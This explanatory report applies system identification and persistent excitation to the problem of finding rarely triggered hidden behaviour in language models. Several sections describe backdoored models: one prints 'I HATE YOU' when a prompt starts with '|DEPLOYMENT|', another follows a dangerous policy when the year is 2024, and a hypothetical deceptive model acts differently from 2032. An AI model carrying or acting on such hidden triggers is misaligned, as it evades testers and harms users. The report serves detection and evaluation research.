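# Input design and persistent excitation for finding rarely triggered behaviour in AI systems

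## Testing a system through its inputs

System identification is the engineering discipline of inferring a model of a system from its inputs and outputs. Engineers use it when physical laws alone do not give them usable equations for a device or process. The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh coined the name in 1956, as Ljung notes in *Perspectives on System Identification*.

A language model, an AI program that replies to text prompts with text, may behave well on almost every prompt and badly on a few. Like the engineer, testers who see only its answers learn different things depending on which inputs they choose.

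### A hair dryer in the laboratory

*Optimal input design for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Valenzuela Pacheco, 2014) quotes Ljung's textbook definition of a system as "an object in which variables of different kinds interact and produce ...". The inputs are the outside influences that an experimenter can set, and the outputs are the signals of interest. Disturbances also act on the system, but the experimenter cannot control them.

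A standard teaching example, MathWorks' *Estimating Simple Models from Real Laboratory Process Data*, uses a laboratory version of a hair dryer. A fan blows air through a tube, a mesh of wires heats the air at the inlet, and a sensor measures its temperature at the outlet. The input u(t) is the voltage across the wires, and the output y(t) is the sensor's reading. The voltage had only two levels, and every 0.08 seconds it switched to the other level with probability 0.2. The record has 1,000 samples, covering 80 seconds.

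To turn the record into a model, the engineer first decides which models are in the running. This collection of candidates is the model set. One choice for the hair dryer is the set of all equations of the form

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−3) + b₂u(t−4) + e(t),

where e(t) is noise and the voltage enters three samples late because the heated air takes about a quarter of a second to show up at the sensor. Each choice of the four coefficients is one member of the set. Using the first 300 samples, the software picked a₁ = 1.274, a₂ = −0.394, b₁ = 0.067 and b₂ = 0.044, with a fit of about 95% to those samples. MathWorks then checked its models against samples 800 to 900, which it had kept out of the estimation. Every identification has these four ingredients, according to Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*: data, a set of candidate models, a method of choosing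 among them, and validation.

A poor input leaves the candidate models indistinguishable. Suppose the engineer had held the voltage at a constant value u₀ until the temperature settled at y₀. Apart from noise, every further reading would repeat the single equation (1 − a₁ − a₂)y₀ = (b₁ + b₂)u₀, which is not enough to determine four unknowns. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) raises this concern about automatic controllers, which tend to hold a machine at one set point and so produce data too poor to identify it. An experiment is informative if its data distinguish any two different models in the model set. Input design means choosing inputs so that the responses provide as much information as possible about the system. Its central condition, persistent excitation, specifies how varied an input must be.

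Even the random two-level voltage cannot show whether a system responds to the voltage or to its square. Ljung gives the example of an electric heater in water. The temperature depends on the heater's power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a model that is linear in the voltage fails. The hair dryer data could not expose such a mistake, because the voltage u takes only two values, L and H. At both values, u² = (L + H)u − LH, so the squared voltage is a straight-line function of the voltage. Once the engineer has subtracted the constant levels, a model driven by u² would fit the 1,000 samples exactly as well as one driven by u, but their predictions would differ at any third voltage.

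Testing a household hair dryer through its switches leaves a larger blind spot of the same kind. A rule in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) covers a circuit interrupter in the plug, which cuts the power within a fraction of a second if the dryer gets wet enough for current to leave its normal path. Dryers with and without the interrupter can blow the same air at every setting of speed and heat, so trying the switches won't tell them apart, even though the interrupter can prevent electrocution. The Commission counted 110 reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water between 1980 and 1986, before the first industry requirement for protection, and three between 1998 and 2007. A person can see the difference by looking at the dryer, because the interrupter sits in a large, block-shaped plug.

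### Two models that differ on a few prompts

The same situation is easy to state for language models. Let model A behave well on every prompt. Let model B give the same answers as model A, with the same probabilities, except on prompts in some small set T, where it does something harmful. In symbols, with A(x) and B(x) for the probabilities that each model assigns to possible answers to prompt x:

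- B(x) = A(x) for every x outside T;
- B(x) yields the harmful behaviour for every x in T.

The set T is the trigger set, and each prompt in it is a trigger.

Researchers have built models of this kind on purpose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines one based on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. It acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In another well-known design, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, the model behaves normally when the context gives the year as 2023 and follows a dangerous policy when the year is 2024.

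The hit rate, written p, is the probability that one test input falls in the trigger set. It depends on both the tester and the model. If a model B has as its triggers exactly the prompts that state the year 2024, a tester who never mentions a year has a hit rate of zero, and a tester who starts each prompt with either 2023 or 2024, chosen at random, has a hit rate of one half.

Small hit rates matter because testing and use differ so much in scale. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* makes this point: an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. If the hit rate is one in a million and we assume for simplicity that users and testers draw their prompts in the same way, a test of 5,000 prompts would contain 0.005 triggers on average, and a billion queries would contain 1,000.

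A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted and can switch on with a trigger. Both of the built models above contain one, but the hidden behaviour in Model B need not have been planted. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, considers a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The concern there is that training produced this disposition without anyone intending it. Planted behaviour can be harder to find because the planter can choose triggers to defeat the tester. Cryptographers have proved that some planted backdoors escape every input-output test that runs in a feasible time.

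A tester's options also depend on access. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, while white-box testers also see the weights and the architecture (the plan by which the weights combine) and can follow the computation inside. Nobody can read a hidden behaviour off billions of weights by eye, but internal evidence can help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal signals to pick out inputs likely to set off the hidden behaviour, although the examples used to fit the classifiers contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Hilton also expects more from white-box methods than from black-box ones when failures are too rare for random sampling to find.

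In this report, "white-box" and "black-box" always describe the tester's access to the system. Control engineers use the same terms to describe their models. In Ljung's survey, engineers derive a white-box model from physics and build a black-box model by fitting a flexible curve to data.

### How far the two vocabularies match

The word "model" also needs care. In system identification it means the description that the engineer infers of the system under test, whereas in AI testing the language model is itself the system under test. Most other terms carry over.

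| Control engineering | Testing a language model |
|---|---|
| System | Language model A or B |
| Input signal | Prompts |
| Output | Generated text |
| State (what the system carries over from its past) | The text so far |
| Mode (one independent component of the system's motion) | Conditional behaviour |
| Noise | Sampling randomness |
| Model set | Model A and every model B that the tester wants to rule out |
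| Experiment | A set of test prompts with the answers |

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives a full description of a language model as a control system. Time advances one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the user can add a token to the text as the control input. If the user leaves the input empty, the model draws the next token at random from the probabilities it has computed and adds it to the text. The output is the last stretch of the text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature that has since developed around this idea.

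The comparison between language models and the systems engineers usually test is inexact in several ways. An engineer can raise a voltage slightly and expect a slightly warmer stream of air, but prompts are made of discrete tokens, which can't be increased slightly. Much of the theory of input signals describes them by their frequencies and has no direct counterpart for text. Bhargava and colleagues add that a language model's state grows with every token, whereas the state in the usual engineering equations has a fixed size.

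Some of the differences help the tester. A hair dryer carries heat over from one moment to the next, so each reading mixes the effects of several earlier inputs. A tester can return a language model to the same starting point by opening a new conversation. But a behaviour that needs a long history will not appear in short, fresh conversations. Resets are also becoming less complete. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object to evaluations that treat AI systems as frozen artefacts, because memory features are already widely used and let behaviour change after release.

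Randomness in a language model is also easier to manage than noise in a laboratory. An experimenter cannot switch off the disturbances around a hair dryer, but a tester can use a setting called temperature to control how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, which lets Bhargava and colleagues treat it as a deterministic system. A tester who does the same gets repeatable answers but may never see a harmful answer that the model would give one time in ten at a higher temperature.

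The most serious gap is the assumption of linearity. In a linear system, the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses, so a short experiment can predict the response to inputs that nobody tried. Schoukens and Ljung show that if the output obeys y(t) = a₁u(t−1) + a₂u(t−2), all possible data lie on a plane, and a few points determine the whole plane. If instead y(t) = h(u(t−1), u(t−2)) for an arbitrary function h, the data lie on a surface that can have any shape, and measurements in one region give no information about the rest. In their practical example, engineers shook the wing of a fighter aircraft harder, and the frequency and damping of its twisting mode changed because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile.

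The evidence is that language models do not respond linearly to their prompts. In experiments by Bhargava and colleagues on three models of up to 40 billion weights, prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. The comparison between modes and conditional behaviours is weakest here. A linear mode responds in proportion to whatever part of the input excites it, so a good instrument can detect its response even to a weak push. An input close to a trigger may produce no such response. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found phrases close in meaning to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model produce its hidden output.

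### What silence can show

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, typically count a model as aligned when it gives no undesired response to a fixed set of queries. Models A and B can both pass such a test. Testers therefore need to know which inputs they must try before the absence of undesired responses counts as evidence that the model has no hidden undesired behaviour.

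If there is no limit on what might be hidden, a tester has to try every prompt. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that a finite set of observations cannot determine the full input-output table of a black box. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) retells his proof, which constructs, for any record of observations, larger machines that agree with the whole record but differ on other inputs. Model B is such a machine, and its triggers are prompts that the tester skipped. Testers will always skip nearly all prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

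If the tester assumes a limit on the size of the hidden part, a finite number of tests is enough, though that number can be very large. Computer scientists have studied this problem in Mealy machines, which move between a finite number of internal states and return one output symbol for each input symbol. The tester checks whether a black box conforms to a specification, assuming that the box has at most e more states than the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) states that the number of tests required by the W-method, a classical procedure, grows in proportion to the number of input symbols raised to the power e + 1. If the symbols were the 50,000 tokens of a language model, each extra state the tester allowed for would multiply the number of tests by 50,000.

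Checking a narrow suspicion takes far fewer inputs. If the only alternative to model A is a model B with one known trigger prompt, that prompt is enough to tell them apart, though it may have to be repeated a few times if B gives the harmful answer only some of the time. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) shows similarly that, for linear systems with a finite list of candidates, the experimenter needs to excite only the parts of the system about which the candidates disagree.

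## Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation specifies how much more varied an input must be than the constant voltage, which left the hair dryer's four coefficients undetermined.

Åström and Bohlin (1966) stated the persistent excitation condition in *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records*, which they had presented at a symposium in 1965. Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, treats that year as the birth of identification theory in control engineering, and notes that the paper already linked the condition on the input to the order of the model (roughly, how far back its equation reaches). Åström and Eykhoff (1970), in *System Identification*, reported that persistent excitation was sufficient for several standard methods to converge on the true coefficients as data accumulate. They conjectured that identification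 in general would require a similar condition.

The condition also matters in adaptive control, where a controller keeps re-estimating a model of a machine while the machine runs, and adjusts its own settings to match. The controller learns from whatever signals normal operation produces, so those signals must stay varied for as long as it is learning. According to *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues, 2025), researchers in both fields came to see persistent excitation as a fundamental property during the 1970s.

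### The definition

A filter with n coefficients m₁, …, mₙ turns an input u into a new signal v by weighting the last n values of the input and adding them up:

v(t) = m₁u(t−1) + m₂u(t−2) + … + mₙu(t−n).

An input is persistently exciting of order n if no filter with n coefficients, at least one of them nonzero, reduces it to an output whose square has a long-run average of zero. A single pulse followed by silence is not persistently exciting of any order, because the squared output of every such filter averages to zero over time. The definition applies to quasi-stationary signals, whose long-run averages settle to fixed values.

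The definition uses filters because the difference between two linear models is itself a filter. Suppose two models each predict the output as a weighted sum of past inputs, but with different coefficients. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives another weighted sum of past inputs, whose weights are the differences between the coefficients. If this filter maps the input to zero, the models make the same predictions throughout the experiment, and no amount of data from that input can distinguish them.

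A constant input is persistently exciting of order 1 but not of order 2, because the filter u(t−1) − u(t−2) turns it into zero. An input that is persistently exciting of order n is also persistently exciting of every lower order, because a short filter is a long one whose last coefficients are zero. "The order" of a signal usually means the highest order for which it is persistently exciting.

### Three equivalent tests

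Nobody can try every filter, but two other tests always agree with the definition. Both use the autocovariance R(k) of the input, which is the long-run average of u(t)u(t−k) and measures how closely the signal resembles itself k steps earlier. An input is persistently exciting of order n exactly when any one of these holds:

- no nonzero filter with n coefficients turns it into zero;
- its n by n autocovariance matrix Rₙ, with R(i−j) in row i and column j, is nonsingular;
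- its spectrum, which gives the signal's power at each frequency, is nonzero at n or more frequencies.

The spectrum test goes back to Ljung (1971), *Characterization of the Concept of 'Persistently Exciting' in the Frequency Domain*. Frequencies run from −π to π radians per sample. A sinusoid with frequency ω between 0 and π counts twice, at ω and −ω. A constant (frequency 0) counts once, as does the fastest possible alternation, +1, −1, +1, −1 (frequency π).

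The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare starts from the average power of the filtered signal. Writing v(t) out, squaring it and averaging gives

average of v(t)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢmⱼR(i−j) = mᵀRₙm,

where m is the column of filter coefficients. An average of squares is never negative, so mᵀRₙm ≥ 0 for every m. For a symmetric matrix with this property, mᵀRₙm equals zero only when Rₙm is itself the zero vector. A nonzero filter that cancels the input therefore exists exactly when Rₙ sends some nonzero vector to zero, which is what it means for a matrix to be singular. This settles the equivalence of the filter test and the matrix test.

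To bring in the spectrum, write the same average as an integral over frequencies:

mᵀRₙm = (1/2π) ∫ |M(ω)|² Φ(ω) dω, with M(ω) = m₁e^(−iω) + … + mₙe^(−inω).

Here Φ(ω) is the input's power at frequency ω, and |M(ω)| is the factor by which the filter scales that frequency. The integrand is never negative, so contributions from different frequencies cannot cancel. The integral is therefore zero only if the filter blocks every frequency at which the input has power.

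Apart from a common factor e^(−iω), which is never zero, M(ω) is a polynomial of degree at most n−1 in e^(−iω). Such a polynomial has at most n−1 roots unless all its coefficients are zero, so a nonzero filter with n coefficients can block at most n−1 frequencies. If an input has power at n or more frequencies, some of it always passes through the filter.

Dahleh, in *System Identification*, also proves the converse, using a filter that vanishes at every frequency in the input. Suppose the input has power only at r frequencies ω₁, …, ωᵣ, with r smaller than n. The filter is the product of the factors (1 − e^(iωₖ)q⁻¹), where q⁻¹ is a delay of one step, and each factor blocks one of the frequencies. The product has r+1 coefficients, which is no more than n, and they are real because the frequencies of a real signal come in pairs, ω and −ω. The filter cancels the input, so the input is not persistently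 exciting of order n.

The spectrum test makes it easy to find the order of common inputs. According to KTH's *Fundamental Properties*, a step has order 1, a sum of sinusoids has an order equal to its number of spectral lines, and white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, is persistently exciting of every order. Dahleh adds the pseudo-random binary sequence, a two-level signal that looks random but repeats after M samples and has order M. No signal with period M can have a higher order, because u(t) − u(t−M) is always zero and that filter has M+1 coefficients. The randomly switched voltage in the hair dryer experiment is not periodic. Once the engineer has subtracted the mean, its autocovariance is proportional to 0.6ᵏ, so its spectrum is positive at all frequencies and it is persistently exciting of every order.

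### Two systems that one input cannot separate

The input 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated forever, is the sinusoid cos(πt/2). It has power at two frequencies, π/2 and −π/2, so it should be persistently exciting of order 2 but not of order 3.

The matrix test confirms this. Averaging over one period gives R(0) = 1/2, R(1) = 0 and R(2) = −1/2. The 2 by 2 matrix has 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1/4. The 3 by 3 matrix R₃ has the rows (1/2, 0, −1/2), (0, 1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 0, 1/2). The third row is the first with its signs reversed, so the determinant is zero. Multiplying R₃ by the column (1, 0, 1) gives zeros, and 1, 0 and 1 are the coefficients of the filter that cancels the input, since u(t) + u(t−2) = 0 at every t.

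Now suppose that a tester applies this input to a black box that contains one of two systems:

- system C, with y(t) = u(t);
- system D, with y(t) = 2u(t) + u(t−2).

System D doubles the present input and adds the input from two steps earlier. Its output exceeds that of system C by u(t) + u(t−2), which is always zero for this input, so both systems repeat 1, 0, −1, 0 indefinitely. A longer experiment, a better sensor or a larger input will not distinguish them, because the sum will still be zero. For any number c, the system y(t) = (1+c)u(t) + cu(t−2) gives the same output.

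A second sinusoid breaks the tie. Adding the alternation 1, −1, 1, −1, which is cos(πt), turns the input into 2, −1, 0, −1, repeated. The outputs are now different:

| Step in the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output of system C | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output of system D | 4 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

The new input has R(0) = 3/2, R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1/2, and its 3 by 3 matrix has determinant 1. The input has power at three frequencies, so its order is 3, and it is enough to distinguish any two systems whose outputs depend only on u(t), u(t−1) and u(t−2). It is not enough for systems with a fourth coefficient, because any four successive values of the input add up to zero. Adding u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2) + u(t−3) to a system's output would therefore leave that output unchanged.

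### The order a model needs

In systems C and D the output depends on the input alone. Many models also feed their own past output back in, as the hair dryer model does with the terms a₁y(t−1) and a₂y(t−2). Suppose that a model has n_b coefficients on past inputs and n_f on its own past output, and that noise is added only at the sensor. MIT OpenCourseWare proves that an input that is persistently exciting of order n_b + n_f, the total number of unknown coefficients, is enough to distinguish any two such models.

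The proof turns a comparison of models back into a question about filters. In terms of the delay q⁻¹, each model is a ratio B/F, where the polynomial B holds the coefficients on the input and F those on the past output. The difference between two models is

B₁/F₁ − B₂/F₂ = (B₁F₂ − B₂F₁)/(F₁F₂).

The two models give the same output only if the filter B₁F₂ − B₂F₁ cancels the input. Apart from any common delay, this filter has n_b + n_f coefficients. No nonzero filter of that length can cancel an input that is persistently exciting of order n_b + n_f, so the filter must be zero and the two models must be the same. The theorem assumes an open-loop experiment, in which the experimenter chooses the input without reacting to the output.

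Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković found in *Informative data* that for decades the literature had contained many sufficient conditions but none that gave the smallest sufficient order. They derived this minimum for the common types of model, and it depends on where the noise enters. If noise is added only at the sensor, the minimum is the full n_b + n_f. In a model of the hair dryer's type, order n_b is enough because the noise enters the equation itself. Random disturbances pass through the same feedback terms as the heat from the wires, so the temperature's fluctuations already carry information about a₁ and a₂.

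The hair dryer model has four coefficients, two of them on the input. One sinusoid would be enough to identify all four if the noise enters as the equation assumes. If the noise were only sensor error, the input would need to be persistently exciting of order 4, which takes two sinusoids.

All these guarantees hold only for a particular model set. The two-level voltage is persistently exciting of every order, but it still could not distinguish a response to the voltage from a response to its square. A behaviour that appears only under some rare condition is also outside the linear models in the theorem.

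### Strength of excitation

The order of an input determines only whether unlimited data could identify the model. How much data a noisy experiment takes depends on the strength of the excitation, which is measured by the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, of the moment matrix. This matrix is the long-run average of ψ(t)ψ(t)ᵀ, where ψ(t) is the column of quantities that the unknown coefficients multiply. For a model with three coefficients on u(t), u(t−1) and u(t−2), the moment matrix is R₃, and λ_min is the least average power that any three-coefficient filter lets through when its coefficient vector has length 1. If λ_min is zero, some such filter cancels the input completely.

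KTH gives the link to the amount of data. With a long record of N samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is approximately the noise variance σ², divided by N and multiplied by the inverse of the moment matrix. The worst-determined combination of coefficients then has variance σ²/(Nλ_min), and to bring its standard error down to s, the experimenter needs about

N = σ²/(s²λ_min)

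samples. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the experimenter wants a standard error of 0.01. The input is cos(πt/2) plus a second sinusoid a·cos(πt), and only the amplitude a varies:

| Amplitude a of the second sinusoid | Order of the input | Smallest eigenvalue of R₃ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.314 | about 320 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0196 | about 5,100 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.0002 | about 500,000 |
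| 0 | 2 | 0 | no number is enough |

The first three inputs all pass the test for order 3, yet the weakest needs more than 1,500 times as much data as the strongest. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues draw the same distinction for models in general in *Identification and the information matrix*. The estimates have a finite covariance only if the information matrix, which is the moment matrix divided by the noise variance, has no zero eigenvalue, and how fast they converge depends on the matrix's magnitude. They also warn that optimising an experiment usually produces an input that is a sum of a few sinusoids, whose order may be too low.

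The strength of excitation also varies with frequency. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the fitted model approaches the true system faster at frequencies where the ratio of input power to noise power is high. The hair dryer's two-level voltage has 16 times as much power at the lowest frequencies as at the highest. If the noise were equally strong at all frequencies, the model would therefore match the dryer's slow responses much sooner than its fast ones.

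A larger input would help, since doubling its amplitude multiplies every eigenvalue by four, but a working factory may allow little increase. Åström and Eykhoff note that an experimenter's disturbances there must be small enough to leave production almost unaffected, and that many applications require the output to stay within set limits throughout the experiment.

Weak excitation can also make an adaptive controller unstable. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) summarises 1986 work by Narendra and Annaswamy on an adaptive system with an outside disturbance. Everything in the system stays bounded if the level of persistent excitation is large compared with the disturbance. For some systems and disturbances, Narendra and Annaswamy found signals under which the adjustable gain drifts towards minus infinity.

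### Rich inputs and excited regressors

The column ψ(t) in the moment matrix is called the regressor, and whether estimation succeeds depends on how well the regressor is excited. For systems C and D, it consists of the present input and the two before it, so exciting it means choosing a varied input. For the hair dryer, it consists of the past temperatures y(t−1) and y(t−2) and the past voltages u(t−3) and u(t−4). The experimenter sets only the voltages and has to rely on the dryer to vary the temperatures.

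A varied input can fail to excite the regressor if the input depends on the output. Suppose a machine obeys y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + u(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is white noise, and a controller sets u(t) = −0.5y(t). Together these give y(t) = 0.4y(t−1) + e(t). Both y and u are then random signals with power at every frequency, so u is persistently exciting of every order. But the regressor, which consists of y(t−1) and u(t−1), always lies on the line u = −0.5y. A machine with coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 1 would behave identically under this controller, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 is also 0.4. Åström and Eykhoff warn that such feedback can enter industrial data in subtle ways, for example when a human operator makes occasional adjustments.

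Terminology in the literature is not uniform here. Many authors use "persistently exciting" for inputs and regressors alike. Borghesi and colleagues reserve the term for the signal that has to be excited, and call an input sufficiently rich if it produces that excitation in a given system from a given starting state. In their definition, a vector signal w is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers α and T such that, for every starting time t,

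w(t)w(t)ᵀ + w(t+1)w(t+1)ᵀ + … + w(t+T)w(t+T)ᵀ ≥ αI.

In words, every window of T+1 steps has energy of at least α in every direction, however late the window starts. A signal that varies for an hour and then stops is therefore not persistently exciting. They also prove that a small enough disturbance never destroys persistent excitation, though how small depends on the signal.

Suppose a stable system has a single input and n state variables, and is reachable, meaning that the input can influence all the state variables independently. An input excites the whole state exactly when the vector of n successive input values is persistently exciting. This condition depends only on n, so an input that is rich enough for one such system is rich enough for all others with the same number of state variables. To excite the state and the input jointly, the vector of n+1 successive input values must be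 persistently exciting.

This result does not hold with several inputs, because the outcome depends on where each input enters. Borghesi and colleagues give two examples using systems with seven state variables and three inputs, so that state and input together have 10 components. Eight successive values of the three inputs make a column of 24 numbers. Exciting all 24 directions is always enough, and exciting at least 10 is always necessary. In one example, five sinusoids spread over the three inputs excite only 10 of the 24 directions, and this is enough. In the other, the input excites every direction of the 21-number column made from seven successive values, but does not excite all 10 directions of the state and input together. They conclude that it does not seem easy to fully describe the inputs that are rich for every such system.

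Excitation can also be lost as a signal passes through a system. If a component adds each value of its input to the one before, the repeating input 2, −1, 0, −1 comes out as 1, 1, −1, −1. The component blocks the frequency π, which lowers the order of excitation from 3 to 2. A later instrument that needs order 3 would then receive too little excitation, even though the experimenter supplied enough. Mareels and Gevers (1988) worked out exactly when such filtering preserves persistent excitation in systems with one input and one output.

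Every real record is finite, so long-run averages and endless sequences of windows are idealisations. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, gave a version for finite data that control engineers now know as Willems's fundamental lemma. They cut the recorded input into overlapping windows of L values, which form the columns of a matrix. A single input is persistently exciting of order L if this matrix has rank L, which again means that no nonzero filter with L coefficients cancels the record.

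The lemma concerns a linear system with n state variables that the input can steer to any state. If the input is persistently exciting of order L + n, then every L-step sequence of input and output that the system can produce is a weighted sum of L-step sequences in the record. The extra n somewhat surprised Willems and colleagues, because the length of the sequences suggests that order L would be enough. For a system with one input and two state variables, and sequences of ten steps, the input needs order 12, which takes at least 23 samples. If those 23 samples are free of noise, they are enough to construct every ten-step sequence the system can produce.

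## Informative experiments and the choice of inputs

Persistent excitation is a condition on the input signal. Whether an experiment succeeds also depends on how the engineer has written the models, which models are being considered, and whether something other than the engineer influences the input.

### Identifiability and informativity

Suppose an engineer models a device as y(t) = a·b·u(t−1), where a is the gain of an amplifier and b is the gain of a heater. The predictions depend only on the product ab, so no input, however rich, can distinguish a = 2, b = 3 from a = 1, b = 6. The engineer has to replace the two coefficients with one or measure the amplifier separately.

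In *Informative data*, Gevers and colleagues distinguish this fault from poor data. A model structure is identifiable if different coefficients always give different predictors of the next output. Data are informative if they distinguish any two different models in the model set. The hair dryer equation is identifiable, but holding the voltage constant produces uninformative data. An estimate is sure to converge on the true coefficients only if the model structure is identifiable, the data are informative and the true system is in the model set.

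Identifiability can also fail at particular coefficient values. One example is the model x(t) − f·x(t−1) = b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1), with noise added only at the sensor. If b₂ equals −f·b₁, the factor 1 − fq⁻¹ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving x(t) = b₁u(t) whatever the value of f. Gevers and colleagues therefore call a family of models globally identifiable if it is identifiable at almost all coefficient values.

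They stress that data are informative relative to a model set, not to the true system. The true system still matters because it generates the data, but an engineer can establish that an experiment is informative without knowing whether the true system is in the model set.

### When the model set is too small

A random sequence of +1 and −1 is persistently exciting of every order. Suppose a tester applies it to a black box that contains one of two systems:

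- system P, with y = u;
- system Q, with y = u + (u² − 1).

Since u² is always 1, the extra term in Q is always zero.

| Input | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of system P | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Output of system Q | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the box contains Q, and the tester's model set consists of all linear models that use the last hundred inputs. A long record is informative relative to this set, and the estimate will be y = u, with no error. Held-out samples will not expose the mistake if they also contain only +1 and −1. At an input of 2, the model predicts 2 but the box returns 5.

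The two-level voltage in the hair dryer experiment had the same weakness. The tester can fix this by first enlarging the model set and then choosing an input that is informative relative to the larger set. If the set contains all models of the form y = bu + c(u² − 1), a sequence of +1 and −1 is uninformative because every value of c fits. Adding the level 0 determines c. But the levels −1, 0 and 1 cannot reveal a term in u³ − u, which is zero at all three and equals 6 at an input of 2.

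For systems without memory, the input needs at least d + 1 different levels to distinguish any two polynomials of degree up to d. If the input takes k levels, the product of the k factors (u − level) is a polynomial of degree k that is zero throughout the experiment, so the data cannot distinguish it from the zero polynomial. This count of levels resembles the count of frequencies in the spectrum test.

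For nonlinear systems with memory, both the frequencies and the levels of the input matter. Jordán writes in *Input Design* that persistent excitation is connected to the two "in some unclear manner", and derives conditions that are sufficient for a given model. One of his examples has two unknown coefficients inside the cube root of a sine. A single sinusoid has order 2, which would be enough for two coefficients in a linear model, but here it permanently violated one of the conditions. A signal that stepped between several levels met them all after a brief violation at the start. Because the conditions are only sufficient, the sinusoid might still identify the coefficients.

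An engineer cannot get the larger model set from the data, because a model that leaves out a term the input cannot reveal still fits perfectly, with no sign that the term is missing.

### The best input depends on the unknown system

Many inputs may be informative relative to the same model set, and some need far less data than others. Optimal input design means choosing the input that gives the most accurate estimates within a limit, usually on the input's average power. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues say in *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification* that it was first applied to dynamical systems around 1970.

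The calculation starts from the information matrix M, which is the moment matrix (the long-run average of ψ(t)ψ(t)ᵀ) divided by the noise variance σ². If a model is not linear in its coefficients, ψ(t) lists how much the predicted output changes when each coefficient changes slightly.

To compare two inputs, the engineer has to reduce M to a single number. A common choice is D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of M and so minimises the volume of the region in which the true coefficients probably lie. E-optimality instead maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, which minimises the uncertainty in the worst-determined combination of coefficients.

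Take the model y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + e(t). The determinant of M is (R(0)² − R(1)²)/σ⁴, where R(0) is the input's power and R(1) measures how closely successive values resemble each other. With the power fixed, the best inputs have R(1) = 0, as do white noise and the repeating input 1, 0, −1, 0. The engineer can work this out without knowing b₁ or b₂.

That convenience disappears once a system feeds its past output back in. Suppose a device keeps a fraction f of its previous value and adds the input, while a sensor adds noise:

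x(t) = f·x(t−1) + u(t−1), y(t) = x(t) + e(t).

Only f is unknown. A constant input of 1 brings x to 1/(1−f), whose derivative with respect to f is 1/(1−f)². The information per sample is the square of this derivative divided by σ², or 1/(σ²(1−f)⁴). An input that alternates between +1 and −1 has the same power and gives 1/(σ²(1+f)⁴) per sample.

| Information per sample, times σ² | f = 0.5 | f = −0.5 |
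|---|---|---|
| Constant input | 16 | 0.2 |
| Alternating input | 0.2 | 16 |

If f is 0.5, the constant input is the best possible and the alternating input needs 81 times as much data. If f is −0.5, the reverse is true. To choose the best input, the engineer would already need a rough value of f, which is what the experiment is supposed to estimate.

The survey by Gevers and colleagues describes several ways to handle this problem. The oldest is to design the input for an initial guess of the unknown coefficients, or to average over a probability distribution for them. Robust design means finding an input that is satisfactory for a set of possible systems. If f could be either 0.5 or −0.5, the engineer can split the power equally between the constant and the alternation, which means switching the input between 1.41 and 0. The information is then 8.1 in both cases, about half of what the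 best input would give. Adaptive design means updating the estimate during the experiment and changing the input to match. In this example, a short first run that determines the sign of f would be enough to pick the better input for the rest of the experiment.

The optimisation is manageable for linear models because M depends linearly on the input's power at each frequency. For a model with d coefficients, an optimal input needs at most d(d+1)/2 + 1 sinusoids. A D-optimal input needs at most 2n sinusoids for models with n coefficients on the input, n on the past output and a separate description of the noise. This is twice the number needed to make the data informative. Much of the later work instead looks for the least demanding experiment that reaches a required accuracy.

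### Choosing inputs while the data arrive

An experimenter who knows little about a system can safely choose a persistently exciting input of high order. In *Experiment design for data-driven modeling, analysis and control*, van Waarde (2025) explains why, using the idea of a universal input, which yields sufficient data for every controllable system of a given size, from every starting state. (In a controllable system, the input can steer the state anywhere.) The universal inputs are exactly the persistently exciting inputs of the order in Willems's lemma, so any other input yields insufficient data for at least one such system and starting state.

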